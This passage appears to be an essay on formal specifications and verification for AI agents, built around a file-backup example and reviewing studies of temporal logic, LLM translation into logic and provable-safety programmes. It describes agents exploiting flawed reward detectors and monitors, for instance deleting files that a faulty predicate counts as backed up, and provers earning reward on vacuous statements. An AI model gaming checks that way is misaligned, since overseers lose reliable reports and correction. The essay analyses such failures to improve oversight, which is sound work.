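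This can happen even if the agent has no concept of deception, because training favours whatever behaviour earns more reward, as it did with the exploitable rewards that automated methods generated for robot hands. A shield or tool-call monitor that relies on the same predicate would also allow the deletion.

The owner could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for the final test. This helps if the two detectors miss different violations, though retraining after every failed test would gradually select for policies whose violations the second one misses too. Opening the backups and checking them by hand is more reliable. If the owner does this for 299 randomly chosen episodes and finds no loss, the violation rate is below 1% with 95% confidence, whatever the detectors miss.

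Another option is a stricter definition of the predicate, such as

$$\textit{backed\_up}(f) \leftrightarrow \exists g\,\big(\textit{on\_tape}(g) \wedge \textit{contents}(g) = \textit{contents}(f)\big)$$

A program can compare two files exactly, which more or less solves the problem of the empty copy. (Using an SMT solver as the labelling function would put such a definition in the formula, where people can see it.) There is no comparable check for `irreplaceable(f)`, because any definition of it introduces further predicates that someone has to judge.

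### Whether anyone can formalise harm

"Harm" is the hardest case. Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that a complete specification of it is mathematically impossible. Let $O$ be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let $I$ be the information in the specification. The entropy $H(O)$ measures how uncertain the classification is. If half of all situations are harmful, it is 1 bit. The mutual information $I(O;I)$ measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem states that some always remains:

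$$I(O;I) < H(O)$$

In the proof sketch, harm is external to the specification, so it contains information that the specification lacks. But a perfect specification would determine harm completely and lack none of that information, which is a contradiction.

But the first step assumes the conclusion. A fact can be outside any formula and still be possible to specify. For example, whether a file is on the tape is outside any formula, but a program that reads the tape can get it right every time, and then the two sides are equal.

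Young also suggests estimating $H(O)$ from how much people disagree about which situations are harmful, but disagreement is a different quantity. If everyone agreed on which situations in a set were harmful, and exactly half were, $H(O)$ would be 1 bit and disagreement would be zero.

The informal part of the paper is more convincing. A list of harmful states fails because chemotherapy is harmful in one context and beneficial in another. Predicting harm fails when the harm is discovered only years later, as algorithmic bias sometimes is. A rulebook fails once people start to care about a kind of harm it has no category for. People also mean different things by "harm". If half of them meant physical injury, a quarter emotional distress and a quarter financial loss, what Young calls the "semantic entropy" of harm would be 1.5 bits. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will write a complete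 definition, but they don't prove that no one can.

The owner of the disk needs only a constraint, not a definition of harm. A constraint has to exclude one kind of harmful run without excluding too many harmless ones, whereas a definition has to pick out exactly the harmful runs. For example, "Stop the arm whenever a hand is over the board" prevents broken fingers without defining injury, though it also forbids many moves that would have hurt nobody. Young concedes that physical harms may be easier to specify than psychological ones.

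Young considers a similar objection from medicine, where doctors make life-and-death decisions without a complete definition of health. Young replies that AI systems act faster, on a larger scale and in every domain, and don't start out with human values. This reply also gives some reason to doubt narrow constraints. The owner of an agent that can only copy, delete and wait can list most of the few ways it could do harm, but a list for an agent that can send messages, spend money and write software will have gaps, and nobody will know where they are.

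### Goals and rewards written by non-experts

Even with perfect predicates, someone has to write the specification. *Goals vs. Rewards* (Rani, Booth and Sreedharan, 2025) tested whether people without AI expertise find goals easier to write than rewards. Fifteen participants watched videos of a robot moving a suitcase, a robot stacking blocks and a self-driving car collecting a passenger. For each video, they wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the behaviour. The goal was a list of facts that had to be true at the end, and the reward was a grid of scores, each for taking a particular action while a particular fact was true.

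About 18% of the goals were correct, compared with 47% of the rewards, although the researchers had expected goals to be easier to get right. The most common mistake, which made the goal impossible to achieve, was to include facts that were true only in the middle of the video, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase" when the robot puts it down before the end.

Two follow-ups closed the gap. When the videos highlighted which facts became false, five new participants got 73% of goals and 67% of rewards right. In a simpler version, 15 people gave each fact a score without choosing actions, and got 67% of both right. Another 15 people picked which of three videos matched a given specification, and were right 93% of the time with goals and 91% with rewards.

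People nevertheless preferred goals. In the main test, 87% found them easier to specify than rewards. Participants took an average of 82 seconds to write a goal and 149 to write a reward, and they rated writing goals as less mentally demanding.

The scoring slightly favored rewards, because ambiguous rewards counted as correct and incomplete goals did not. If the ambiguous rewards were counted as wrong, 38% of rewards would still be correct, about twice the figure for goals. The samples are small, though, and Rani and colleagues call their findings preliminary. All the tasks were fully predictable, with only six or seven facts each.

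We can also learn little from the study about formulas like the owner's, because the study's goals were plain conjunctions of facts, with no quantifiers and no way to mention time. The participants who listed "holding the suitcase" seem to have been describing a sequence of events, which temporal logic can express as `F(holding ∧ F delivered)`. A richer language might have suited them better, if they could learn to write it.

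### How people misread temporal formulas

The evidence on that is discouraging. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning whose introduction to LTL contained an error. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. They went on to test students on a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

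| Group | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

People found formulas harder to write than to read, and an owner has to write them. The most common mistake was leaving out "always", written G. Without it, the owner's rule becomes `∀f (deleting(f) → backed_up(f))`, which applies only to the first step. An agent can then satisfy the rule by waiting one step before deleting the thesis, even if the thesis isn't backed up.

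When reading formulas, half of the 57 students forgot that "until" requires its second part to come true eventually. When writing them, several people produced variants of `(G red) U ¬red` for a light. Under the usual definition of "until", this formula is true whenever the light is off at the first step, although Greenman and colleagues call it unsatisfiable. A program that checked only for contradictions would therefore accept it.

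Checking someone else's specification is a different skill from writing one. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people formulas in signal temporal logic that restricted how an agent could move in a capture-the-flag game. Participants had to decide whether every plan the formula allowed would win, some allowed plan could lose, or no plan could satisfy the formula. They were right 45% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing.

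People tended to approve the formulas they were shown. They were right more than half the time when a formula was good, but less than half the time when it allowed the agent to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop checking once they find one winning plan. The 13 participants who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but were just as confident when they were wrong. Showing the formula as English text or as a decision tree made no significant difference. The researchers also looked at 25 papers that called temporal-logic specifications interpretable or explainable, and none had tested the claim on people.

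In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder by asking some of their 55 participants to draw example routes that satisfied the formula before giving a verdict. To reject a formula, participants had to find a route that satisfied it but still lost. This time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%. Participants who drew no routes scored 62%, those who drew routes scored 66%, and those who also got feedback on whether their routes satisfied the formula scored 67%. The differences were not statistically significant.

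These results don't show that rewards are easier to check, because picking one matching video out of three, as in the goals-and-rewards study, is much easier than deciding whether every possible plan is acceptable.

### Translation by language models

Perhaps the owner shouldn't write the formula at all. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, tested how often language models turned an English instruction into a formula equivalent to the intended one:

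| Instructions | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small local translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Sentences with unfamiliar nested structures | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

They built the small translator themselves. For the errands and the rover, it answers a fixed set of multiple-choice questions, such as whether the instruction names a place to avoid, and assembles the formula from the answers. Its output is always a well-formed formula, and it runs on a Raspberry Pi.

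An accuracy of 97.2% leaves about 17 errors in 599 rover commands, some of which concern explosives. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether anyone notices the errors before the rover moves.

Models still have more trouble translating English into complicated formulas. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 897 different formulas and described each in several English wordings. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, translated 69% correctly when the prompt included examples, and all the models did worse as the formulas grew. On instructions for a simulated vehicle, Opus 4.7 got 48% right. The software found a controller for 97% of the correctly translated formulas it could handle, and every one of those controllers satisfied its formula.

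Some of the errors were in the English paraphrases. Bayat and colleagues reviewed those that every model had failed on and rewrote 29% of all their paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points.

Rules about people or objects cause additional problems. Under one requirement in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026), only the user who started a call may talk, and other users can only listen. The models often formalised the part about the speaker and left out the part about the listeners, or the reverse. A quantifier over users would cover everyone at once, but a translator would still have to include both parts of the rule.

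*FOL-Proof* (2026) reports on 3,000 translations into first-order logic by language models on one benchmark. Only 692 were correct. Another 1,288 were malformed, and a program can reject these immediately. The other 1,020 were well-formed but had the wrong meaning, and *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning* (2026) points out that standard parsers and theorem provers don't detect such errors automatically.

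### Checks for contradictions and vacuous rules

Programs can still catch some wrong formulas if the designer gives them a few facts about the task. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical errors in first-order translations, partly from a study of 604,000 mistakes by students. They include confusing "for all" with "there exists", writing "and" for "if-then", and swapping arguments. Suppose the program knows that there are three files, that the log and the video start with backups, and that the agent deletes at most one file per step:

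| What the owner writes | What it means | What a program can find |
|---|---|---|
| `G ∀f (deleting(f) ∧ backed_up(f))` | the agent is always deleting every file | a contradiction with the facts |
| `G ∀f (backed_up(f) → deleting(f))` | the agent is always deleting every file that has a backup | a contradiction with the facts |
| `G ∃f (deleting(f) → backed_up(f))` | at every step, some file is saved or left alone | the facts make it true of every run |
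| `∀f (deleting(f) → backed_up(f))` | the rule applies only to the first step | neither problem |

Without the facts, the program would not flag the first three formulas either, since each is true of some runs and false of others.

The last formula needs a different check. An agent that spends the first step copying a file satisfies it vacuously, meaning that the "if" part was never true. To detect this, a program replaces `backed_up(f)` with "false", so that the rule forbids all deletions at the first step, and tests the runs again. If every run still satisfies the rule, the condition about backups made no difference, and the program issues a warning. The designer can also ask for a witness, a run in which the agent deletes a file and the rule holds because the file has a backup.

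A warning doesn't always indicate a mistake, because some agents never need to delete anything. The faulty rule can also pass without a warning, if the agent happens to delete the log at the first step.

Checking that a formula is well-formed, satisfiable and non-trivial misses many errors in meaning. In the results of *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system that translates natural language into linear temporal logic (LTL), 86.2% of the formulas passed all three checks, but only 27.8% had the right meaning. So at least two-thirds of the formulas that passed were wrong.

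### Refining a formula that is too coarse

A formula may also be correct but too vague for an agent to learn from. Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2026), in *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, present AutoSpec, which tightens such formulas automatically. One formula refines another if every run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one:

$$\text{runs}(\varphi_{\text{new}}) \subseteq \text{runs}(\varphi_{\text{old}})$$

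AutoSpec works on tasks made up of stages, where each stage means reaching one region while staying inside a safe one. If the agent succeeds too rarely at a stage, AutoSpec looks at its runs and tries four repairs in order:

1. Shrink the target region to the part that the agent has managed to reach, and remove places where it got into trouble from the safe region.
2. Add a waypoint between the start and the target.
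3. Remove the starting points from which the agent failed.
4. Look for another route to the target through existing regions.

AutoSpec keeps the first repair that raises the success rate above a threshold the user sets. In one example, an agent has to cross a nine-room building through a middle region, part of which is a trap it can't leave. AutoSpec excludes the trap from the middle region, and the agent then learns to reach a part it can leave.

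Ambadkar and colleagues prove that all four repairs produce refinements, so any run that satisfies the new formula also satisfies the old one. But the old formula may be wrong. If it excludes a run that the owner wants, every refinement excludes that run too. A refinement also may not remove the unwanted runs that the old formula allows, because AutoSpec chooses repairs to make learning easier. The repairs also change what the predicates mean. "In the middle region" now refers to a shape calculated from past runs, so someone who reads only the formula would miss the change.

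### Finding a wrong formula and finding a wrong reward

The owner's rule also has a mistake. It lets the agent overwrite a backup, as Weld and Etzioni's stricter constraint showed. Checks for contradictions and vacuity don't catch this mistake.

A solver can find this mistake if the owner thinks to write a second formula, "at some point the thesis is neither on the disk nor on the tape", and has the solver search for a run that satisfies both formulas. It finds a run in which the agent copies the thesis to the tape, deletes it from the disk and then overwrites the copy with the log. The search covers every run that the rule allows. A designer who tests a reward by training an agent sees only the runs that this agent chooses, and the agent may not overwrite the tape until the reward or the disk changes. With a model of the surroundings, the designer could also search for high-scoring runs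 that lose the thesis, but would first have to decide what counts as a high score.

Rewards also cannot contradict each other the way formulas can. Two rewards that favour opposite behaviours add up to a third reward, and the agent maximises that without reporting a conflict.

The advantage is less clear for people. Bayat and colleagues show users a plain English version of the generated formula and ask them to confirm it before the system builds a controller. But the capture-the-flag players did no better with English text than with symbols, and they tended to approve whatever they read.

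Examples produced by a program may help more. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, a tool that displays behaviours that satisfy a formula. The researchers used it while formalising dangerous traffic situations and found it useful even for people trained in logic. They did not test this in an experiment, however, and drawing examples by hand hardly helped in the capture-the-flag study.

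Siu and colleagues recommend asking people to choose between several specifications, so that they can't simply approve the only one on offer. A program could do this with two translations of the same sentence. If they differ in meaning, it would look for a run that satisfies one and violates the other, such as waiting one step and then deleting the unsaved thesis, and ask the owner whether that is allowed. The owner would judge a run instead of a formula, much as people do when they compare clips to train a reward model. If both translations share the same mistake, comparing them won't reveal it.

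## The case for proving a system safe, and what a proof covers

Statistical tests can show only that the agent rarely breaks the rule. The fourth view is that engineers should prove that the finished agent satisfies the formula on every run its environment allows.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a broad version of this plan. It argues that testing alone can't justify enough confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss a failure that an adversary later finds. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got past its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

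### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The plan has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines, in the model's terms, which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces evidence that the system satisfies the specification in the model, and other people can check that evidence. The evidence can be a proof that no violation is possible or an upper bound on the probability of one.

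In the disk example, the world model describes what copying and deleting do to the disk and the tape, and the specification is the owner's rule. Without a world model, engineers could prove only facts about the agent's outputs, such as that it never issues the command `rm`. They could not prove that the thesis survives, because that depends on what the commands do.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options for each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked:

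| Part | Near the bottom of the scale | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | a trained black-box simulator | causal models that experts have audited | none, because the specification holds in every possible world |
| Specification | the intuitions of human judges | a logical formula whose predicates are neural networks | everything that people might want, in every context |
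| Verifier | ad hoc tests | an automated search for failures | a proof short enough for people to read |

An agent with a specification from the middle column could provably obey the deletion rule and still lose the thesis if the network that evaluates `backed_up(f)` counts an empty file as a backup.

Dalrymple and colleagues require a specification that a system can satisfy completely, so that the system has no incentive to keep optimising. The specification can be a formula or a reward with an upper limit.

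### Proof as a condition for acting

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go further in *Provably safe systems*, calling proof the only path to guaranteed control of AI that is more capable than people. They argue that a hostile AI will very likely find a system's weakness if no proof of safety exists, but that even the most intelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible.

They want hardware to enforce this. Programs would carry proofs that they meet a specification, and chips would not run programs without one. Likewise, a machine that makes DNA would not operate without a proof of safety. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, since checking a proof is much easier than finding it. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a proof checker can be a few hundred lines of code.

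In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, AI would discover an algorithm and then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. They expect the deployed programs to be this kind of code rather than neural networks, whose inner workings they consider too messy to verify. They would start with requirements that are easy to write down, such as "nobody gains access to this computer without valid credentials", and leave "don't drive humanity extinct" for later.

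### A small proof

The disk agent can show what such a proof looks like. Suppose engineers give it a fixed policy. The agent keeps a log of the files it has copied, and adds a file only after comparing the copy with the original. It deletes a file only if the log lists it, and it never overwrites a copy. The engineers want to prove that no file is ever lost:

$$\mathsf{G}\,\forall f\,(\textit{on\_disk}(f) \vee \textit{on\_tape}(f))$$

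Here $f$ ranges over the files the owner has created so far. The standard method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step. An invariant is therefore true at every step of every run.

The formula inside the "always" isn't enough by itself. Consider a state in which the log lists the thesis but the tape doesn't contain it. The thesis is still on the disk, so no file is lost, but the agent may now delete it. This state never occurs, and the invariant has to rule it out:

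$$I:\quad \forall f\,(\textit{on\_disk}(f) \vee \textit{on\_tape}(f)) \;\wedge\; \forall f\,(\textit{logged}(f) \rightarrow \textit{on\_tape}(f))$$

At the start every file is on the disk and the log is empty, so $I$ is true. The engineers then check each thing that can happen:

| Event | What changes | Why $I$ stays true |
|---|---|---|
| The agent copies $f$ successfully | $f$ is now on the tape and in the log | both halves hold for $f$ |
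| A copy fails, or the agent waits | nothing | nothing changed |
| The agent deletes $f$ | $f$ is no longer on the disk | the log lists $f$, so by the second half $f$ is on the tape |
| The owner creates $f$ | $f$ is on the disk | $f$ is on the disk and not in the log |

The completed proof covers any number of files, runs of any length and any failure rate of the tape drive. The theorem that rules out PAC guarantees for formulas like this one doesn't apply here, because the engineers have a model that already lists every event that can happen and don't need to estimate anything from samples.

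The model also assumes that nobody edits a file after the agent has copied it and that no other program writes to the tape. If either assumption is false, the owner can lose work even though the proof is correct.

### Finite models and unlimited ones

A program called a model checker can also check a formula by brute force, evaluating it in each state that a system can reach. Checking a single state is usually fast. A computer can evaluate even the million ground instances of "every file has a copy" for 1,000 files in well under a second.

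The number of states is a bigger problem. With 1,000 files, the disk example has $4^{1000}$ states, or about $10^{602}$. Model checkers use many techniques to treat large sets of states as one, but proving the invariant for an arbitrary file avoids enumerating the states altogether.

To automate that reasoning, a program has to decide whether a first-order formula is valid, meaning true in every structure of every size. Here the formula is "if $I$ is true and one of these events happens, $I$ is true afterwards". Gödel proved in 1930 that every valid first-order formula has a proof, so a long enough search will find one. But Church and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide validity in every case. If a formula isn't valid, the search may never end.

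Real disks are finite, but considering only finite structures doesn't make validity decidable. A program can find any finite counterexample by trying larger and larger universes. However, Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no search procedure can confirm every formula that has no finite counterexample.

The disk proof avoids these limits because of its simple form. If some step made $I$ false, $I$ would fail for some particular file. The engineers could remove every file except that one and the one the event concerned, and the counterexample would remain, because a "for all" statement stays true when objects are removed. So they only need to check universes of one or two files. This shortcut doesn't work for the rule that every file has a copy, since removing a file might remove another file's only copy.

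Engineers don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. A reply to Dickson's critical post, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), makes this point against a common objection to the whole plan, that the halting problem makes general verification impossible. The ban on overwriting copies is a design choice of this kind. The reply also helps answer *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, in which Young reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness describes the hardest cases, which a designer can often avoid.

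### Probabilities and neural networks

Sometimes no policy can rule out a violation. Suppose each copy of the thesis fails with probability 0.05, and the agent's comparison overlooks one failure in ten. When it notices a failure, it tries again. When it overlooks one, it deletes the only good copy. A probabilistic model checker finds the probability $x$ of losing the thesis by solving an equation:

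$$x = 0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.9 \times x, \qquad x \approx 0.52\%$$

A realistic model has one such equation for each state, and the program also searches for the worst or best choice of actions. Unlike a statistical test, the calculation has no sampling error, but it is only as accurate as the 0.05 and the one in ten, which someone had to measure. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker are using PRISM, a tool of this kind, to check AI systems that manage business processes.

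If the policy is a neural network, engineers have no short list of rules to reason about. A verifier instead calculates what the network can output for a whole range of inputs. Take a tiny network with one input $x$ between 0 and 1 and two internal units:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

Suppose the agent deletes a file only if $y$ exceeds 0.8, and the engineers want to prove that this never happens. Each unit's value lies between 0 and 1, so a simple interval calculation gives a range of −1 to 1 for $y$, which doesn't rule out values above 0.8. The verifier then splits the inputs at 0.5. Below that point, $h_2$ is zero and $y = x$. Above it, both units are active and $y = 1 - x$. In both cases $y$ is at most 0.5, so the agent never deletes a file.

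Each unit that could be on or off may double the number of cases, so 300 such units could produce $2^{300}$, or about $10^{90}$. Verifiers therefore combine splitting into cases with quick bounds that settle many cases at once. Even then, the verifier that Flinkow and colleagues used couldn't prove their clothing rule for every image, and their networks are tiny compared with a language model.

Engineers can leave a large network unverified and prove properties of the software around it, as with shields and tool-call monitors. *PerMIT* (2026) describes a system that protects the memory of a language-model agent from tampering. Its main theorems hold whatever strategy the agent follows, so the researchers did not have to analyse the language model. The proof checker Lean has confirmed these theorems, but the paper lists parts that Lean has not checked, including the version for several users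 and the probability bounds. While formalising the system, the researchers found and corrected errors in its specification.

### AI systems that write proofs

Proofs about software required a lot of expert labour when Dalrymple and colleagues wrote their paper, but that has changed quickly. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic code, in 125,000 lines of proof. Verification from scratch cost a few dollars per line of the program. According to slides from the Lean FRO (2026), the organisation that develops Lean, one team used AI to verify a safety check in the programming language Move in 27 working days. The estimate without AI was five to six months.

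*CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original took six years, but the agents started from a finished proof. Mathematics has changed in a similar way. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports on AlphaProof Nexus, which combines a language model with machine checking of its proofs. The system attempted 353 open problems from the mathematician Paul Erdős and solved nine, two of which had been open for 56 years.

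The largest example is a proof about Signal, the encryption protocol that also protects WhatsApp messages. People and AI agents produced it with AlphaProof Code, a verification system that Google DeepMind presented in November 2026. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports that the project took four weeks. People and models together translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications, experts reviewed every specification, and agents then wrote the proofs.

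Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that the proof has about 1.2 million lines of Lean on the reasoning behind the protocol. Another 5.3 million lines connect that reasoning to the compiled program, one processor instruction at a time. This second part matters because a compiler can introduce errors that nobody would find in the source code. As a test, the researchers put two previously fixed bugs back into a copy of the program, and the system proved that both versions were insecure.

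According to Libnanews' *Signal*, the 6.5 million lines depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and machine descriptions that people have to trust. The proof also takes the basic cryptographic components for granted. It doesn't cover the rest of the Signal app, so it wouldn't reveal extra code that copied a user's messages before encrypting them.

### Training against a proof checker

Some of these abilities come from reinforcement learning in which the task is to prove a formal statement. AlphaProof, an earlier system, combined a language model with AlphaZero, the algorithm that had taught itself chess and Go (Google DeepMind, 2024). In such a system, the state is the statement to prove and what remains to be shown, an action is a proof step, and the reward comes when Lean accepts a complete proof. Nature Asia (2025) reports that AlphaProof trained on 80 million statements that a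 program had translated into formal language. A supply this large includes easy theorems, so the learner can earn rewards before it can prove hard ones.

This is close to an ideal case for deriving a reward from a formal specification. The checker establishes whether the agent succeeded, so no labelling function has to estimate it from a camera image. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple says this makes the reward much harder to exploit than one based on tests. A program can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, whereas a proof has to cover every case.

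An agent can still benefit from a bad statement. For example, a prover would easily earn its reward for the faulty rule `G ∃f (deleting(f) → backed_up(f))`, because the facts of the disk task make it true of every run. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest training the translator alongside the prover, and accepting a translation as correct if the prover can prove it and it helps prove other statements the way the original would. That may work for textbook theorems, because they are true. It is risky for safety claims, because if an agent is unsafe, the faithful translation of "this agent is safe" has no proof, while an unfaithful translation may have one.

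Most of these systems use a richer logic than first-order logic. Lean's language, a dependent type theory, can quantify over properties and functions as well as objects. The disk proof used this without saying so. To get from "every step preserves $I$" to "$I$ is always true", it relied on the principle of induction:

$$\forall P\,\big(P(0) \wedge \forall n\,(P(n) \rightarrow P(n+1)) \;\rightarrow\; \forall n\,P(n)\big)$$

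The first quantifier ranges over all properties $P$, which first-order logic doesn't allow. First-order logic can state the principle only for one property at a time. So an owner can write a specification in first-order logic and have a computer prove it in a stronger logic.

### What became of the plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Dalrymple originally directed it. The first plan, from 2024, was to show that advanced AI could be useful in areas such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

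In November 2025 ARIA cancelled a planned £18 million for a new machine learning organisation, because Dalrymple expected ordinary frontier models to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway. The agency later dropped its planned second phase, on physical systems. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan relied on the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that progress had disproved it. The hypothesis mattered because a gatekeeper does little good if people can get equally dangerous models without one.

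Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes in its revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. She has turned the programme, which ends in 2027, towards tools for AI-written proofs and, first of all, towards cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. In a further ARIA call for proposals, a separate team attacks each verified system to see whether the proof missed anything.

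The main public effort to guarantee the safety of AI therefore now works mostly on using AI to guarantee the safety of software. This aim is more modest, but there is good evidence that the approach works. Ammann cites an American military programme in which verified components, including an operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a manned helicopter. Secure software also leaves a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage, whatever its goals are.

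### The world outside the model

Dickson doubts that the method can go much further. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules from which to derive guarantees. Even if they did, software would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions.

Dalrymple and colleagues propose DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens. If "certain pathogens" means a list of sequences, the claim is about comparing strings, and engineers could prove it much as they proved the disk rule. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a design system that produces only molecules provably safe for humans. Proving that requires a model of the human body. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls such proofs wildly beyond the state of the art, since biologists don't know the function of about 40% of human RNA. The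 talk supports verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model, and offer several replies. One is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably satisfies the specification for $n$ steps will do so in reality with probability at least

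$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

With ε = 0.001, this is 97% for 30 steps but only 37% for 1,000. A guarantee of 99% over 1,000 steps needs an ε of about one in 100,000. A proof doesn't supply ε, so someone has to estimate it from experience with the model, which brings back the statistical problems the proof was supposed to avoid.

They also argue that an AI can seriously threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This is less convincing than it sounds, because an attacker needs only one plan that works and can adjust it along the way, while a verifier has to account for everything that might go wrong.

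A third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. This seems right and is useful in practice. Once the disk engineers have written down that no other program writes to the tape, they can install a monitor that raises an alarm if one does. But the argument only supports modelling, and doesn't show that the resulting guarantee will be strong.

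People are particularly hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest allowing for any behaviour in a wide class instead of predicting what a person will do, much as engineers designing a shield treat its surroundings as an opponent. Some useful claims then become false. If the disk model lets the owner erase the tape at any time, no agent that ever deletes a file can guarantee that nothing is lost. The engineers would have to weaken the claim to "the agent never causes a loss", and they would then have to define "causes".

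A model can also be wrong about the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through the physical properties of the chips, which the proofs did not cover. Tegmark and Omohundro propose verifying the hardware too, down to its physics. The model would then cover more of the system, but it would still leave some things out.

Proofs that require less expert labour answer one old objection, that verification takes too much of it for anything but small programs. But in The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal's encryption*, the DeepMind researcher Swarat Chaudhuri says that a "long distance" remains before the method can cover all the world's software. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años* notes that DeepMind hasn't disclosed what the Signal proof cost.

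Proofs that are quick to produce can also help find mistakes in a specification. An engineer can put a known bug back into a program and check that the proof fails, as the Signal researchers did, or derive consequences of the specification and see whether any look wrong. When each such check took an expert weeks, few people could run many.

But somebody still has to decide what the specification should be. Tom's Hardware quotes the Signal researchers' main lesson, "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and reports that specifications took most of their effort. Ammann expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, so people will have to examine these carefully. Chaudhuri, as Xataka reports, doesn't want AI to write both the goals and the proofs, since it would be sitting an exam it had set itself. For the disk agent, a person would have to read the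 four events in the table and notice that "the owner edits a file" is missing.
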